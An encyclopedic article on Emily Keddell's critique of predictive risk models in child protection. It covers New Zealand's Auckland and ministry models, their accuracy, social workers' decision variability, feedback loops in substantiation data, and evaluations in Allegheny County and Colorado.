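# Emily Keddell on algorithmic risk tools and professional judgment in child protection social work

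## Keddell, child protection decisions and New Zealand's risk models

Emily Keddell is a professor of social work at the University of Otago, New Zealand, and a critic of predictive risk models in child protection. These algorithms use linked administrative records to estimate how likely a child is to have a later recorded outcome, such as a finding of abuse. The number or band a model gives a child is called a risk score. New Zealand's government took up the idea in 2012, when hardly any other country had tried it, and Keddell has been writing about it since 2014.

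Keddell has taught at the University of Otago since 2005, and the university's staff profile describes a practice background in child protection, residential work with children and family support. Keddell studies why teachers and police officers report families, what social workers do with those reports, and the algorithms that governments have proposed to aid these decisions. The subjects are connected because risk models are trained on decisions that social workers have already recorded. In *Substantiation Decision-Making and Risk Prediction in Child Protection Systems*, Keddell (2016) concluded that such records are too far removed from the true incidence of abuse to justify singling out individual families.

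### From a report to a removal

Oranga Tamariki, the Ministry for Children, has run child protection in New Zealand since 2017. Child, Youth and Family, a service of the Ministry of Social Development, ran it before then.

Suppose a teacher reports that a pupil keeps arriving hungry and has unexplained bruises. This is a notification, which New Zealand calls a "report of concern". A social worker, usually at the National Contact Centre, screens it by deciding whether the agency should look further. According to Oranga Tamariki (2025), the worker reads the report, may go back to the teacher, draws up a chronology of what the agency already holds on the family and may talk to other services, but would not normally speak to the child. A guide called the Decision Response Tool helps the worker choose the response and its urgency, and a supervisor approves the choice. The worker can close the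 report if it is unfounded, if it does not point to harm, or if other people are already keeping the child safe. The worker can also refer the family to a community service.

If the worker screens the report in, a local office allocates it to another social worker, who meets the family. An allegation of serious abuse leads to an investigation with the police; other safety concerns lead to a Child and Family Assessment. After either, the social worker may record a substantiation, the formal finding that abuse or neglect occurred. A family group conference may follow, where relatives and professionals agree on a plan for the child. To take a child into care against the parents' wishes, the agency normally needs an order from a Family Court judge. Social workers and their supervisors control the earlier steps, which supply most of the data for risk models.

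Few reports of concern lead to a substantiated finding or to a child entering care. Keddell counted 146,657 notifications in 2014 and 19,623 substantiated findings, or 13 percent. Only 30 percent of those findings were of physical or sexual abuse, and the rest were of emotional abuse or neglect, which are harder to define. Whitcombe-Dobbs (2025) reports in *Protecting children, helping parents* that people raised concerns about 51,600 children in the year to March 2023, and 780 children entered out-of-home care. Māori families are over-represented at every stage, and more so in care than in reports. According to the Independent Children's Monitor, Māori made up 27 percent of the country's young people, 57 percent of reports and 68 percent of those in care (*One quarter of young Māori with reports of concern about their safety*, release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, 2026).

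### Judgment, checklists and models

At each step, someone has to estimate what will happen to the child if the agency does nothing. New Zealand's social workers have mostly relied on professional judgment for this. They weigh what they have read and seen, consult a supervisor and apply broad guidance.

An actuarial tool replaces part of the weighing with a checklist. The worker answers a short set of questions, each answer carries a fixed weight, and the total puts the family in a risk band. Agencies in other countries have used such checklists for about thirty years. A predictive risk model uses no answers from the worker. Software applies weights derived from past cases to data from government databases, and can score a family that no social worker has met.

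The Ministry of Social Development's report *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014) concluded that actuarial tools predict harm more accurately than professionals do. Keddell (2019), in *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection*, accepts that most, though not all, of them do, so her case does not depend on social workers predicting harm better. But professionals' predictions are a low standard for comparison, and the ministry's own review of the literature found limited accuracy in nearly every tool for predicting maltreatment. The review also cited a Canadian task force that had advised against screening families at all, because of the many false alarms and the harm of labelling parents as potential abusers.

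### The two models

The ministry commissioned the first New Zealand model from a University of Auckland team led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan. The team reported in 2012 and published its results the next year in *Children in the Public Benefit System at Risk of Maltreatment* (Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues, 2013). It linked welfare benefit records to child protection records for 57,986 children born between January 2003 and June 2006 who had been part of a benefit claim before the age of two. The model was built to predict whether a child would have a substantiated finding of any kind of maltreatment by age five.

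The team started with 224 variables, including the caregiver's age, time spent on unemployment benefit, a partner's criminal record and earlier findings about other children in the family. A stepwise procedure removed those that contributed little, leaving 132. In use, the software would have calculated a new score whenever a caregiver started a new benefit, changed benefit type or changed partner.

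This Auckland model could score only families on benefits, which concerned both its developers and its critics. Ministry analysts therefore built another model that covered nearly all births. They described it in the feasibility report and then in a journal article, *Predictive modeling* (Wilson, Tumen and colleagues, 2015). By linking birth registrations, benefit and child protection records, and the parents' criminal sentences, they covered about 94 percent of newborns, more than 60,000 children a year. They trained the model on findings by age two, because a short window keeps the data recent, then checked its scores for children born in 2007 against findings up to age five.

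Three predictors stood out in the ministry's model:

- other children in the family who had been in contact with child protection services in the past five years
- the length of time the mother or main caregiver had spent on a benefit in the past five years
- a parent or caregiver who had been in contact with child protection services as a child

Mental health, family violence, single parenthood, the caregiver's age, criminal sentences and the local child protection office also contributed to the predictions. The ministry warned that these are markers and cannot be read as causes. Two of the top three predictors are records of the child protection agency's own past activity. The analysts left out ethnicity because it barely improved the predictions, yet Māori children made up 69 percent of those with the 3,000 highest scores, compared with 61 percent of the children with findings by age two.

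### How often the scores were right

In the Auckland model, 47.8 percent of children in the top tenth of risk had a substantiated finding by age five, compared with 13.3 percent of the whole sample and 1.7 percent of the bottom tenth. In the ministry's model, the figure for the top tenth was 25.5 percent. These top-tenth percentages are positive predictive values, meaning the share of children flagged as high risk who go on to have the predicted outcome. The other flagged children are false positives.

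Of 1,000 children in the top tenth of the ministry's model, about 255 later had a finding and 745 did not. Of 1,000 children picked at random from the same births, about 48 would have had one, based on the 4.8 percent rate for all children. The model did more than five times better than chance, but it was wrong about three out of four children it flagged and missed nearly half of the children it was meant to find.

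Where an agency sets the threshold decides which kind of error it makes more of. The ministry's figures for the 62,273 children in its 2007 group, of whom 3,008 had a finding by age five, run as follows:

| Group flagged | Children flagged | Later finding | No finding (false positives) | Children with findings who were missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 623 | 263 | 360 | 2,745 | 42.2% |
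| Top 5% | 3,114 | 951 | 2,163 | 2,057 | 30.5% |
| Top 10% | 6,227 | 1,585 | 4,642 | 1,423 | 25.5% |
| Top 20% | 12,455 | 2,258 | 10,197 | 750 | 18.1% |

Keddell's 2016 article misstates the accuracy for the top 5 percent as 31.6 percent, though this doesn't affect its argument. In the ministry's table, 31.6 percent is the share of all children with findings who fell into that group, and the positive predictive value is 30.5 percent.

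The drop from 48 to 25.5 percent partly reflects the different groups of children the two models score, so it does not by itself show that the ministry's model is worse. A tenth of the Auckland sample is some 1,700 children for each year of births, all from families on benefits, where findings are far more common. The ministry's summary of the 2012 report, *Vulnerable children: can administrative data be used to identify children at risk*, gives the rate by age five as 13 percent for children seen on a benefit before age two and 1.4 percent for the others. A tenth of all births is more than 6,000 children and includes many more from lower-risk families. If the ministry's model flags only its top 3 percent, or 1,868 children, its positive predictive value rises to 33.9 percent. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from timing, since the Auckland team could score a child as late as the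 second birthday, when that child might already have a file.

A "false positive" here means only that nobody recorded a finding by age five. Much abuse never comes to light, so some of the 745 children may have been maltreated. The ministry expected the share of children in its top 5 percent who had findings to reach four in ten by age ten. Some findings may also be wrong, because a finding is a social worker's decision, and social workers differ over similar families. For these reasons the ministry held that nobody could measure the true accuracy of its models.

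In a 2015 post on the blog Reimagining Social Work, Keddell objected to the word "accurate", arguing that passengers would not use it for a service whose plane had a 48 percent chance of arriving. The developers preferred a comparison with mammography, which separates women with and without breast cancer about as well as their model separated children with and without later findings. That comparison uses the area under the curve, which was 76 percent for the Auckland model. This is roughly the probability that a case with a later finding gets a higher score than a case without one, so a model that scored cases at random would get 50 percent. It measures how well a model ranks children, not how many of the flagged families are false positives. The plane comparison is also unfair, because planes nearly always arrive and findings of abuse are uncommon. What happens to the 745 matters more, since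 a needless investigation can do a family great harm, while a needless offer of home visits does little. Keddell's post considered both possibilities.

### The developers' case

Vaithianathan and colleagues started from the fact that an agency cannot help every family intensively and so has to choose among them. They thought an automated score would be a better way to choose than the methods in use. A score is fast and cheap because it uses data the government already holds and no worker has to fill in a form. It can combine more information than a person could read in the time available, which matters most at screening, where the load is heavy. Oranga Tamariki received more than 108,000 reports of concern in the year to June 2025, an increase of 44 percent, according to its statement *Independent Children's Monitor review progress on Dame Poutasi recommendations*. The same record also always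 produces the same score. The developers argued that clinicians who cannot weigh dozens of factors at once fall back on rules of thumb, which may be biased as well as inaccurate.

They estimated the cost of preventing findings of maltreatment through the Nurse Family Partnership, a home-visiting programme that had cut maltreatment by 46 percent in an earlier trial and cost about US$9,500 per family. Offering it only to the riskiest tenth in the Auckland model would cost about $41,000 for each child who avoided a finding, compared with about $157,000 if it were offered to every family on a benefit. They assumed that the programme would work as well in New Zealand as it had in the trial. The ministry also made an argument about timing, estimating that in at least half of the cases its model would flag, the newborn was not yet known to child protection services or to the main home-visiting programme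 by three months of age.

Both teams were frank about limits. The Auckland developers wrote that a model cannot replace a fuller clinical assessment, and worried about stigma and about what an agency would owe a child whose high-scoring parents turned down help. The ministry's analysts noted that their records held almost nothing about what protects a child, such as support from the extended family. They also took a position close to Keddell's, warning that professionals who rely on a tool may give too little weight to what they can observe themselves, and urging caution about showing scores to front-line staff at all.

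### The trial that never ran

Officials had three uses in mind: scoring every baby at birth, sorting reports at intake, and planning services by neighbourhood. The first caused controversy. In November 2014 Anne Tolley, the new Minister for Social Development, received a plan for a two-year "observational study" in which officials would score a group of children at birth, then track what happened to them and which services they received. According to Bukowitz and O'Loughlin (2021) in *Governing by Algorithm*, Tolley took this to mean that the ministry would withhold help from children it believed to be in danger. She wrote on the paper, "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats," and ordered the work to stop.

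The ministry had not meant to withhold anything. Tim Dare, the ethicist who had reviewed the model, replied publicly that the children would have received the same services without a study. Vaithianathan had pressed for the tool's early use and expressed frustration, because risks pile up while a family waits. Apart from the misreading, Tolley could not see what an official would say when visiting a family with a high score and no history of harm, and did not believe the public had consented to the idea. The ministry's chief executive, Brendan Boyle, later drew a similar lesson about the need to win professionals' support. None of this concerned the quality of the data, which is the centre of Keddell's criticism, so the cancellation does not show whether that criticism is right.

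The ministry also tested predictive modelling at intake, on children who had already been reported, as the New Zealand Family Violence Clearinghouse noted in *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling*. In her 2019 article, Keddell mentions a 2017 study that compared a model's accuracy at intake with social workers', and notes that political concern about the experimental design stopped further New Zealand research on putting such tools to use. Vaithianathan and colleagues also developed a screening tool for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

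New Zealand has not gone back to the idea of risk scoring. In June 2026, Oranga Tamariki (2026) answered an information request by listing the AI tools it had introduced or was introducing. They were two versions of Microsoft's Copilot office assistant, two cybersecurity tools, a coding assistant, software that tags documents for accessibility, and an agent, then in pilot, that finds policy guidance for staff. None of them scores a child or a family. The ministry was looking into further AI projects for the 2026/27 financial year but did not name them.

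## Why social workers decide differently, and what a model learns from it

Anything that influences social workers' findings also influences the models trained on them. Between 2015 and 2017, Keddell and Ian Hyslop of the University of Auckland studied decision variability, which means different decisions about families in similar circumstances. They first asked practitioners to judge an invented family, to hold the facts constant, and then interviewed workers in child protection offices.

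### The same family, judged by 67 people

Sixty-seven practitioners completed the online survey, 46 from Child, Youth and Family and 21 from non-government agencies that support families. They had an average of 13 years' experience. At each of the case's four stages, they rated the risk to the children and chose what to do. Wilkins and Keddell (2024) later reused the case in *Risk perceptions and experience in child protection decision-making*. In their version, a school reports concerns about neglect and difficult behaviour involving two children, aged five and six, and the police have been to the home twice in six months over domestic violence. Next, the family's money troubles and the mother's poor mental health emerge. At stage four, the children disclose physical abuse.

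At stage one, 33 percent of the practitioners thought the agency should record a finding of abuse, 44 percent thought it should not, and the rest did not know. They had all read the same text, so nothing about the family can explain the split. They agreed more as the information became fuller and more serious, but never entirely. Many real notifications are as vague as the information given at stage one.

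Workers' views of risk also differed by employer. At stage two, 71 percent of workers in non-government agencies saw substantial risk, compared with 35 percent of statutory workers. By stage four, the two groups held very similar views on whether to record a finding.

Respondents mostly agreed that the family's problems were financial stress, domestic violence, the parents' own childhoods and limited parenting skills. They disagreed about how dangerous these problems were and when the state should act. One respondent wrote that a social worker might think little of a smack with a wooden spoon because a grandmother used to do it, while another social worker would call it abuse. Teaching everyone the same list of risk factors would probably not remove such differences.

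The survey randomly described the family as Māori to some respondents and as Pākehā (of European descent) to others. This made no difference at stage two, when the family's ethnicity first appeared, but a gap opened as the allegations grew more serious. At stage four, respondents who had read about a Māori family were closer to "forming a belief" that the children needed care and protection, which is a legal threshold for going further. This was the only statistically significant difference. Ratings of safety were similar for both versions, and so was the share of statutory workers who would apply for court orders. With so few respondents and so many comparisons, one significant result could be due to chance. The written comments showed a similar pattern, though. At stage three, 8 of 34 responses about the Māori family said it had no safety factors, compared with 1 of 22 about the Pākehā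 family. Keddell later wrote in *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* that social workers perceived Māori children as riskier than others in the same situation, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

Wilkins and Keddell gave the case to 65 social work students, 25 in Wales and 40 in New Zealand. A student's first rating of risk predicted their later answers better than their country did, and students with less experience of care work gave higher first ratings. The students' views had largely converged by stage four. In a real office, though, a worker who saw little risk at stage one might close the case, and then nobody would discover the facts that led the students to agree. The students were volunteers, not yet practitioners, so the results are only suggestive. If the link with experience holds for qualified staff, it matters in New Zealand, where 63 percent of Oranga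 Tamariki's staff had less than three years' experience, according to a 2021 figure that Wilkins and Keddell cite.

In a Norwegian study, *Unwanted variability in child welfare decision-making*, Nordmo, Wilkins and Nordmo (2025) asked 49 child welfare workers to rate the care in ten invented cases from 1 (severe neglect) to 9 (normal care). Agreement was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. About a quarter of the variation arose because some workers were harsher than others across all ten cases. The rest was harder to predict, since the same worker could be stricter than colleagues on one case and more lenient on the next. Six months later, 44 workers rated separate concerns, such as alcohol use or violence, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Agreement rose to 0.54, but the improvement was not significant. These workers judged alone, whereas Norwegian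 agencies make major decisions in teams, so the study probably overstates how much final decisions vary.

### What workers said in three offices

In December 2016 Keddell and Hyslop visited three of the agency's 58 offices, where they interviewed 26 people and held focus groups with 25 participants. They report in *I'm in two minds about it* that the Office of the Chief Social Worker chose the offices and left out any with known problems, so their account may understate the difficulties elsewhere.

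Workers found the extreme cases easy to decide. They intervened when a hospital had confirmed an injury, and they referred families who only had trouble budgeting to a community agency. The hard cases in between involved children who had witnessed domestic violence, long histories of low-level neglect, or parents with intellectual disabilities. The offices differed most obviously in these cases. If a school worried about a stressed sole parent, the semi-rural office would assess the family, while the two urban offices would probably close the case.

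Keddell and Hyslop organised the causes using Baumann and colleagues' decision-making ecology. In this framework, a decision results from the case, the worker, the agency and outside conditions acting together. The framework also treats a case as a series of decisions, so an early difference can carry through to removal. In *Networked Decisions*, Keddell and Hyslop used the same interviews to sort the influences on threshold decisions into those inside an office and those between offices.

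The workers themselves put most weight on four causes, including workload. One worker had 30 cases and thought a caseload of about ten would let her respond properly to every family. Workers put families in crisis first, so other families might wait for months, and some of their problems had eased by the time anyone looked. A similar family that was assessed promptly could have received an intervention.

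A shortage of foster placements also changed decisions. When an office had no good placement for a child, workers tolerated more harm at home before seeking removal, especially in cases of long-term neglect. A child with relatives ready to help could enter care sooner than a child who had suffered similar harm but had no such relatives.

Workers also differed in how they dealt with parents. Some spent time with a family and learned who could help. Others, according to their colleagues, relied on the written file and were quicker to seek a child's removal. One worker had listed a mattress on the floor as a sign of risk, which others might not have. Several people said that middle-class parents, who were more defensive and more likely to have lawyers, made social workers guarded. A worker at one office complained that managers told Māori and Pasifika families to turn to relatives for help but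 gave Pākehā families what they asked for.

The fourth cause was how each office, and especially its supervisors, handled cases. Some supervisors expected a social worker to form a belief alone and then argue for it, while others called a meeting first. Several participants thought that differences between supervisors explained the differences between decisions.

Assessment tools hardly featured in these accounts. One supervisor said that nobody in the office used the decision-making tool because it took too long, and another described an audit that checked whether a report used the child's name in every sentence. Workers often filled in a form after they had decided. The exception was the case consult, a structured discussion in which a worker sets out the risks and protective factors and explains the reasoning to colleagues, who can challenge it. Workers said it brought in other views,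 made them less anxious and separated what could change in a family from what could not. Its creators intended families to take part, but only one respondent mentioned this.

In these interviews, people describe what they believe influences them, and they may be wrong. The interviews still suggest that workers value a tool more for prompting debate than for its answers.

### Discretion with accountability

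Some of the workers doubted that consistency was the right aim, and one asked how similar two families can be. Keddell had argued in an earlier review of the research, *Current Debates on Variability in Child Welfare Decision-Making* (2014), that a state agency owes every child the same protection and every parent the same respect. If similar families in one country face different thresholds, the law is arbitrary. But an ethics of care, which bases duties on particular relationships, may justify some differences. A social worker who has earned a mother's trust may safely try a plan that would be reckless with a stranger, and a comparison of the bare facts would not show this.

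Keddell and Hyslop concluded that some variation in decisions is inevitable and desirable, but the principles behind decisions and the resources available to families should be consistent. Workers need discretion because families are complex and the future is uncertain. That discretion has limits, and workers should be accountable for their reasoning and for what happens to the child. Keddell and Hyslop did not think that more auditing and rule-following would achieve this.

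Their remedies follow from the causes that workers named:

- even workloads across offices, with time to meet families and reflect
- closer supervision of new workers, especially when a case arrives and when they form a belief
- shared case studies for the whole country, with guidance on the types of case that workers found hardest
- feedback on how children and families fared, in place of feedback on compliance
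- a national forum where supervisors compare cases
- more foster carers

Neither phase tested these remedies. Feedback is the hardest to supply, because workers may never hear of abuse that happens after they close a case, and they cannot know what would have happened at home to a child they removed.

Nordmo and colleagues lean further towards standard procedures. They want agencies to measure disagreement regularly, show workers how their ratings compare with those of their peers, and make outcomes depend less on any one person's discretion. They also suggest combining several people's independent judgments, which is similar to the case consult, except that colleagues in a discussion can sway one another. They concede that somebody must still decide whether the strict workers or the lenient ones should change.

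### What the office records teach a model

Developers see this variability as a reason to use algorithms. Cuccaro-Alamin, Vaithianathan and colleagues argued in 2017 that predictive risk modelling is "inherently more consistent" than other ways of assessing risk. Their argument is reasonable, given how much 67 people differed over one family.

Keddell replies that a model trained on substantiations also learns the effects of social workers' workloads, supervisors and thresholds. She found that social workers substantiated 16.2 percent of notifications in Timaru, in the South Island, and 54.1 percent in Taumarunui, in the North Island. The local office was the fourth most predictive of the 13 variables in the ministry's model.

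If each office received the same 100 reports, at these rates Timaru would record about 16 findings and Taumarunui 54. A model that uses the office as a variable would then rate a Taumarunui family as more than three times as likely to have a finding, although the families are the same. That prediction would correctly forecast what the office will record but would be wrong as an estimate of danger to the child. Leaving the office out would not necessarily fix the problem. With equal numbers of reports from each town, the model would start from the average, 35 in 100, and might recover part of the difference from other characteristics that are more common in one town than the other.

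The example assumes that the reports are identical, and real ones may not be. Keddell's own figures for three other offices show why this matters:

| Office | Share of local children notified | Share of notifications substantiated | Share of local children with a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clendon | 9.4% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Ōtara | 4.7% | 45.3% | 2.1% |
| Wairoa | 11.3% | 18% | 2% |

Ōtara's office substantiated notifications at two and a half times the rate of Wairoa's, yet about 2 percent of children in each place had a substantiated finding. Relative to population, people around Wairoa reported more than twice as many children. If they report milder concerns, Wairoa's office would substantiate a small share of notifications even with ordinary thresholds.

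Keddell expected the objection that offices face different levels of need. The ministry kept a variable only if it still improved the prediction after allowing for the others. Keddell reasoned that if the office variable only reflected need, it should have dropped out once the model accounted for time on benefits, criminal sentences and the family's child protection history. This would follow only if those records captured need fully. They held little about overcrowding or drug use, and a town with more drug use could have more abuse than its benefit records suggest. The office variable would then reflect real danger. Differences in services might also explain why the office mattered, since Keddell cites American research in which agencies substantiated cases less often when they could help a family without a finding.

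Other evidence makes it unlikely that need explains everything. In the survey, workers disagreed even when need was held constant. National figures also changed faster than families probably did. Between the nine months to March 2014 and the same months a year later, findings of emotional abuse fell from 7,992 to 6,326 and findings of neglect fell from 3,510 to 2,695. Notifications and findings of other kinds of abuse were stable. Workers had most likely begun to apply a stricter standard to emotional abuse and neglect, the two vaguest categories. A model trained on the earlier records would have kept applying the old standard.

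Differences between offices therefore probably reflect both practice and unrecorded need, in unknown proportions. Researchers could separate the two by sending the same case files to workers in many offices. Keddell and Hyslop's survey was too small to do this.

Substantiations also miss a great deal of abuse. *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* cites a study of New Zealand children born in 1998, of whom 10 percent had a substantiation. In a separate study that followed New Zealanders over time, researchers judged that 10 percent had definitely suffered abuse and a further 27 percent probably had. Substantiations also cover very different kinds of harm. The circumstances that precede sexual abuse may differ from those that precede neglect, and Keddell argues that when a model predicts both together, the useful signals for each can cancel out. The remaining signal may be contact with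 government agencies.

### How one finding leads to the next

Suppose each of the 200 families now has another baby. Of these families, 54 in Taumarunui and 16 in Timaru have a finding on file. Child, Youth and Family's system already alerted staff to newborns whose mothers had earlier findings or had lost children to care, so workers would watch more of the Taumarunui families. Watching a family closely uncovers more incidents, including minor ones that would go unseen elsewhere. An earlier finding can also make a new report look like part of a chronic pattern, and a worker may fear being blamed for overlooking it.

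All this makes a second finding more likely even if the children in both towns are equally safe. The new findings go into the data, and a model retrained on them gives earlier findings more weight. Families the agency has never noticed look safer than they are. If a worker closes a report and later abuse stays hidden, the model's low score counts as a correct prediction.

Earlier findings can still be informative, because some parents who have harmed one child do harm another. The dispute is over how much of the findings' predictive power comes from watching these families more closely. Keddell cites research by Widom and colleagues on adults with histories of childhood abuse or neglect. Child protection services received more reports about these adults than about similar adults without that history, but the two groups were about equally likely to say they had physically or sexually abused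 children. People may well conceal abuse when a researcher asks, but the result casts doubt on one of the ministry's top three predictors, a parent's own contact with child protection services as a child. Nobody has measured how large the feedback loop is in New Zealand.

### Biased people and consistent models

Keddell accepts that human judgment can be unfair. In the 2016 article, Keddell shares the developers' worry about rules of thumb, especially when time is short, information is poor and workers seldom learn how a case turned out. In some studies, social workers predict future harm no better than chance. The article also reports an Israeli experiment in which practitioners read cases that differed in the family's income. When the risk was clearly high, they recommended removal for 87 percent of children from poor families and 26 percent of those from better-off families. *Algorithmic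 Justice in Child Protection* summarises the 2017 New Zealand comparison at intake, in which social workers were 60 percent accurate in estimating future harm and the model was 66 percent accurate.

Keddell responds that a model can be consistent and still biased, because two families who live in the same way may have very different records and so get different scores. She also argues that bias in a score is harder to challenge than bias in a colleague's opinion, because a score looks like objective science and is hard to explain.

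That answer is stronger for some kinds of variation than for others. If one worker is harsh and the next lenient, for reasons unrelated to anything in the records, their differences largely cancel out across thousands of cases. A model trained on those cases may then be more consistent than any of the workers who decided them. Much of the disagreement in the Norwegian study looks like this kind. Variation linked to something on file, such as the office, a benefit or an earlier finding, does not cancel out, and the model learns it as a difference in risk.

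Keddell considers training a model on a different outcome, hospital admissions for injury. These depend less on a social worker's opinion and, in a country with a national health service, cover more of the population. Keddell thinks using them might weaken the effect of surveillance, but the model could still pick up misleading correlations.

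## What happens when a social worker sees a risk score: Allegheny County

Even a model trained on better records could harm practice, depending on what social workers do with its scores. Much of the evidence on this comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016 to make screening more accurate and more consistent, according to its Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

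### How the score enters a decision

The tool covers only notifications that staff may screen out. These concern a risk of harm, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and made up 79 percent of the county's notifications in 2017. The rest allege abuse, and the county must investigate them. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) describes how the first version worked.

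Suppose a neighbour reports that two young children are often home alone. A call screener takes the details and may ring the children's school or doctor. The software looks up everybody connected with the notification, including other adults in the home, and gives each person two scores, one for the chance of another notification and one for the chance of a placement in foster care. The screener sees only the highest of all these scores, a number from 1 to 20. If a placement score is above 18, a notice of "mandatory" screen-in appears instead. Staff can override this default and close the report.

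The screener then recommends closing the report, investigating it, or visiting the home before deciding. A supervisor makes the final choice. If the supervisor screens the family in, a caseworker investigates and decides whether to open a case for continuing services. The county withholds the score from this caseworker to reduce the chance that it will bias the investigation.

Later versions of the tool predict only removal from home. The county's Department of Human Services explained in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that it dropped the other prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Keddell objects to substantiation as a training outcome for a similar reason. Removal, however, is also a decision that officials make.

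### Whether decisions improved

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who work at Stanford University, compared about 31,000 children notified in the 19 months before the tool arrived with about 34,000 notified in the 18 months after its full introduction. In *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection*, Keddell gives their results as follows:

| Measure | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Screened-in children whose cases were then opened | 43.7% | 46.6% |
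| The same, Black children only | 47% | 47% |
| The same, White children only | 39% | 46% |
| Screened-out children with no new notification within six months | 73.9% | 72.3% |

For every 1,000 children screened in, 29 more went on to have an open case, and for every 1,000 screened out, 16 more came back. Keddell notes that the improvement is small and that, even with the tool, 53 percent of the children screened in were false positives on this measure.

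The evaluators' measure was slightly broader than Keddell's description, because they also counted a screen-in as correct if nobody opened a case but someone reported the child again within two months. The changes can't all be attributed to the tool, because the county altered other rules at the same time. For example, it had required a home visit before closing a report about any child under seven, and it lowered that age to four. Screen-outs became less accurate mainly for children aged four to six, whom the home-visit rule no longer covered.

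Keddell objects mainly to using a caseworker's decision to check the tool. She accepts that it is in some ways a good check, since the caseworker has met the family and knows far more than the screener did. But developers justify such tools partly by pointing to bias in human judgment, and here a human judgment serves as the evidence that the tool works. Even a caseworker who hasn't seen the score also knows that a colleague has screened the family in.

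This objection matters more for the racial comparison than for the overall trend. If caseworkers kept the same habits throughout, their biases would affect both periods alike, and the rise of 2.9 percentage points could still be real. But if caseworkers open cases on Black families too readily, similar rates for Black and White children do not mean that screeners were equally accurate for both groups.

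Keddell wanted to see a simpler measure, the share of notified Black and White children whom staff screened in. She thought the evaluation had left it out, but Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince report it under the heading of workload. The share had been falling before the county introduced the tool, fastest for Black children. Afterwards the fall largely stopped, most noticeably for Black children, so more Black families may have faced investigation than if the earlier trend had continued. This gives Keddell's concern some support, though she also warns that screening in fewer Black children could mean protecting fewer of them.

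A later version of the tool did better on screen-outs. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, found that the chance of a new notification within 180 days of a screen-out fell by 1.4 percentage points, compared with the period before any tool. Removals within 180 days of a screen-in fell by 2.7 points, and racial gaps generally narrowed. Yet the share of screened-in children whom the county accepted for services fell by 8 points, although their average risk score had risen. If accuracy were measured by whether the county opened a case, the tool would appear to have made screening much less accurate. The researchers suspect that policy changes explain at least part of this fall, because acceptances also dropped after allegations of abuse, where the tool played no role. As Keddell had argued, caseworkers' decisions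 can evidently change for reasons unrelated to whether the screener was right. The policy changes and the pandemic could also explain some of the good results.

The county had also hoped that screeners would become more consistent. Every screener sees the same score for the same family, so the evaluators expected differences between screeners to shrink. In the first evaluation, they found no significant change in the differences among the 11 screeners with enough cases to compare. Keddell takes this as a sign that many workers used their own discretion, but the evaluators warned that they probably had too little data to detect a change.

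### The New Zealand intake trial

In New Zealand's trial at intake, which Rea and Erasmus reported in 2017, the model's estimates were correct in 66 percent of cases, compared with 60 percent for social workers. Keddell compares this with a review by Bartelink and colleagues, which found that statistical tools improved accuracy by around 10 percent. In a few of the studies they reviewed, people did better than the tools, especially when decisions were complex.

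Comparing a worker's decisions with a model's does not show how well the worker would decide after seeing the score. In a survey that was part of the trial, most practitioners were open to using the tool. A significant minority saw it as a labelling device that focused on risk and played down protective factors. They also noted that the agency's database held unverified information and had no place to record some of the most accurate information about a child.

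### What a score could do to practice

Keddell begins her argument about practice with the social worker's responsibility for decisions. New Zealand law requires a social worker to "form a belief" before legal proceedings, and professional codes also treat the decision as the worker's own. When a child dies, the public often blames the social worker, even if the whole system failed.

A screener may think a report is minor but see a score of 18. If the screener closes the report and someone later hurts the child, the score on file will look like an ignored warning, so going along with the score is safer for the screener. But if the score was wrong and a family goes through a needless investigation, the screener still has to answer for it, despite having no control over how the software reached 18. Keddell calls this position a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare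 Elish, because a worker can absorb the blame for a system much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

The screener's colleagues also have to justify the decision to the parents. If a worker says a teacher saw bruises, the parents can offer an explanation. They can do little with a score that neither they nor the worker can trace to particular facts. Keddell adds that Allegheny County declined to publish the weights of the variables in its model. Without seeing the reasoning, parents cannot correct mistakes in it. Workers who believe they owe families an explanation but cannot give one may feel they are betraying their own ethics, which Keddell calls a moral injury.

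Using a score also means judging a family by what happened to other families with similar records. Keddell argues that child protection works like a legal process, in which people have a right to a decision based on their own conduct. Scoring everyone in a household makes the problem worse, because a relative's history can raise the risk attributed to a parent.

The records leave out much of what distinguishes one family from another, such as a grandmother who has moved in to help or counselling the parents have paid for. Keddell cites a study by Bosk in which child welfare workers complained that statistical tools penalised parents for having more than three children, or for having them close together, regardless of how this affected the particular family.

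Keddell ends her argument with the relationship between worker and family. Social workers have to reduce harm as well as predict it, and for that they may need a father to talk honestly about his drinking, or a mother to accept help she did not ask for. This takes trust. Keddell expects parents who learn that a computer has rated them "high risk" to feel judged and stigmatised, which could damage their relationship with the worker even if the score was right.

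Keddell qualifies one part of this argument, the fear that workers will defer to a tool's recommendations. She reports that a quarter of the practitioners using the Allegheny tool overrode its recommendations, and concedes that workers may feel less pressure to defer than she had suggested. The figure does not show how many workers deferred, since those who followed a recommendation may have agreed with it. Keddell concludes that much depends on how an agency introduces and manages a tool.

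### A randomized trial in Colorado

Keddell made this argument in 2019, before anyone had published a randomized trial of such a tool's effect on children's injuries. Grimon and Mills (2025) describe such a trial in *Better Together?*, which they ran in one of Colorado's largest counties. Teams of about six workers met each weekday morning and had to agree unanimously on which notifications to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to one of two groups. Scores were available to the team for one group and withheld for the other. Children who were reported again stayed in the same group.

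The score ran from 1 to 20 and reflected the predicted chance that the child would enter foster care within two years. It drew on the family's history but not on the new allegation. Managers encouraged teams to consult the score but did not check whether they did. According to meeting notes, teams looked at it in at least 73 percent of cases. A score of 20 meant a predicted 48 percent chance of removal, so if the prediction was accurate, about half the children with that score would stay at home. This illustrates Keddell's point about judging a family by its group.

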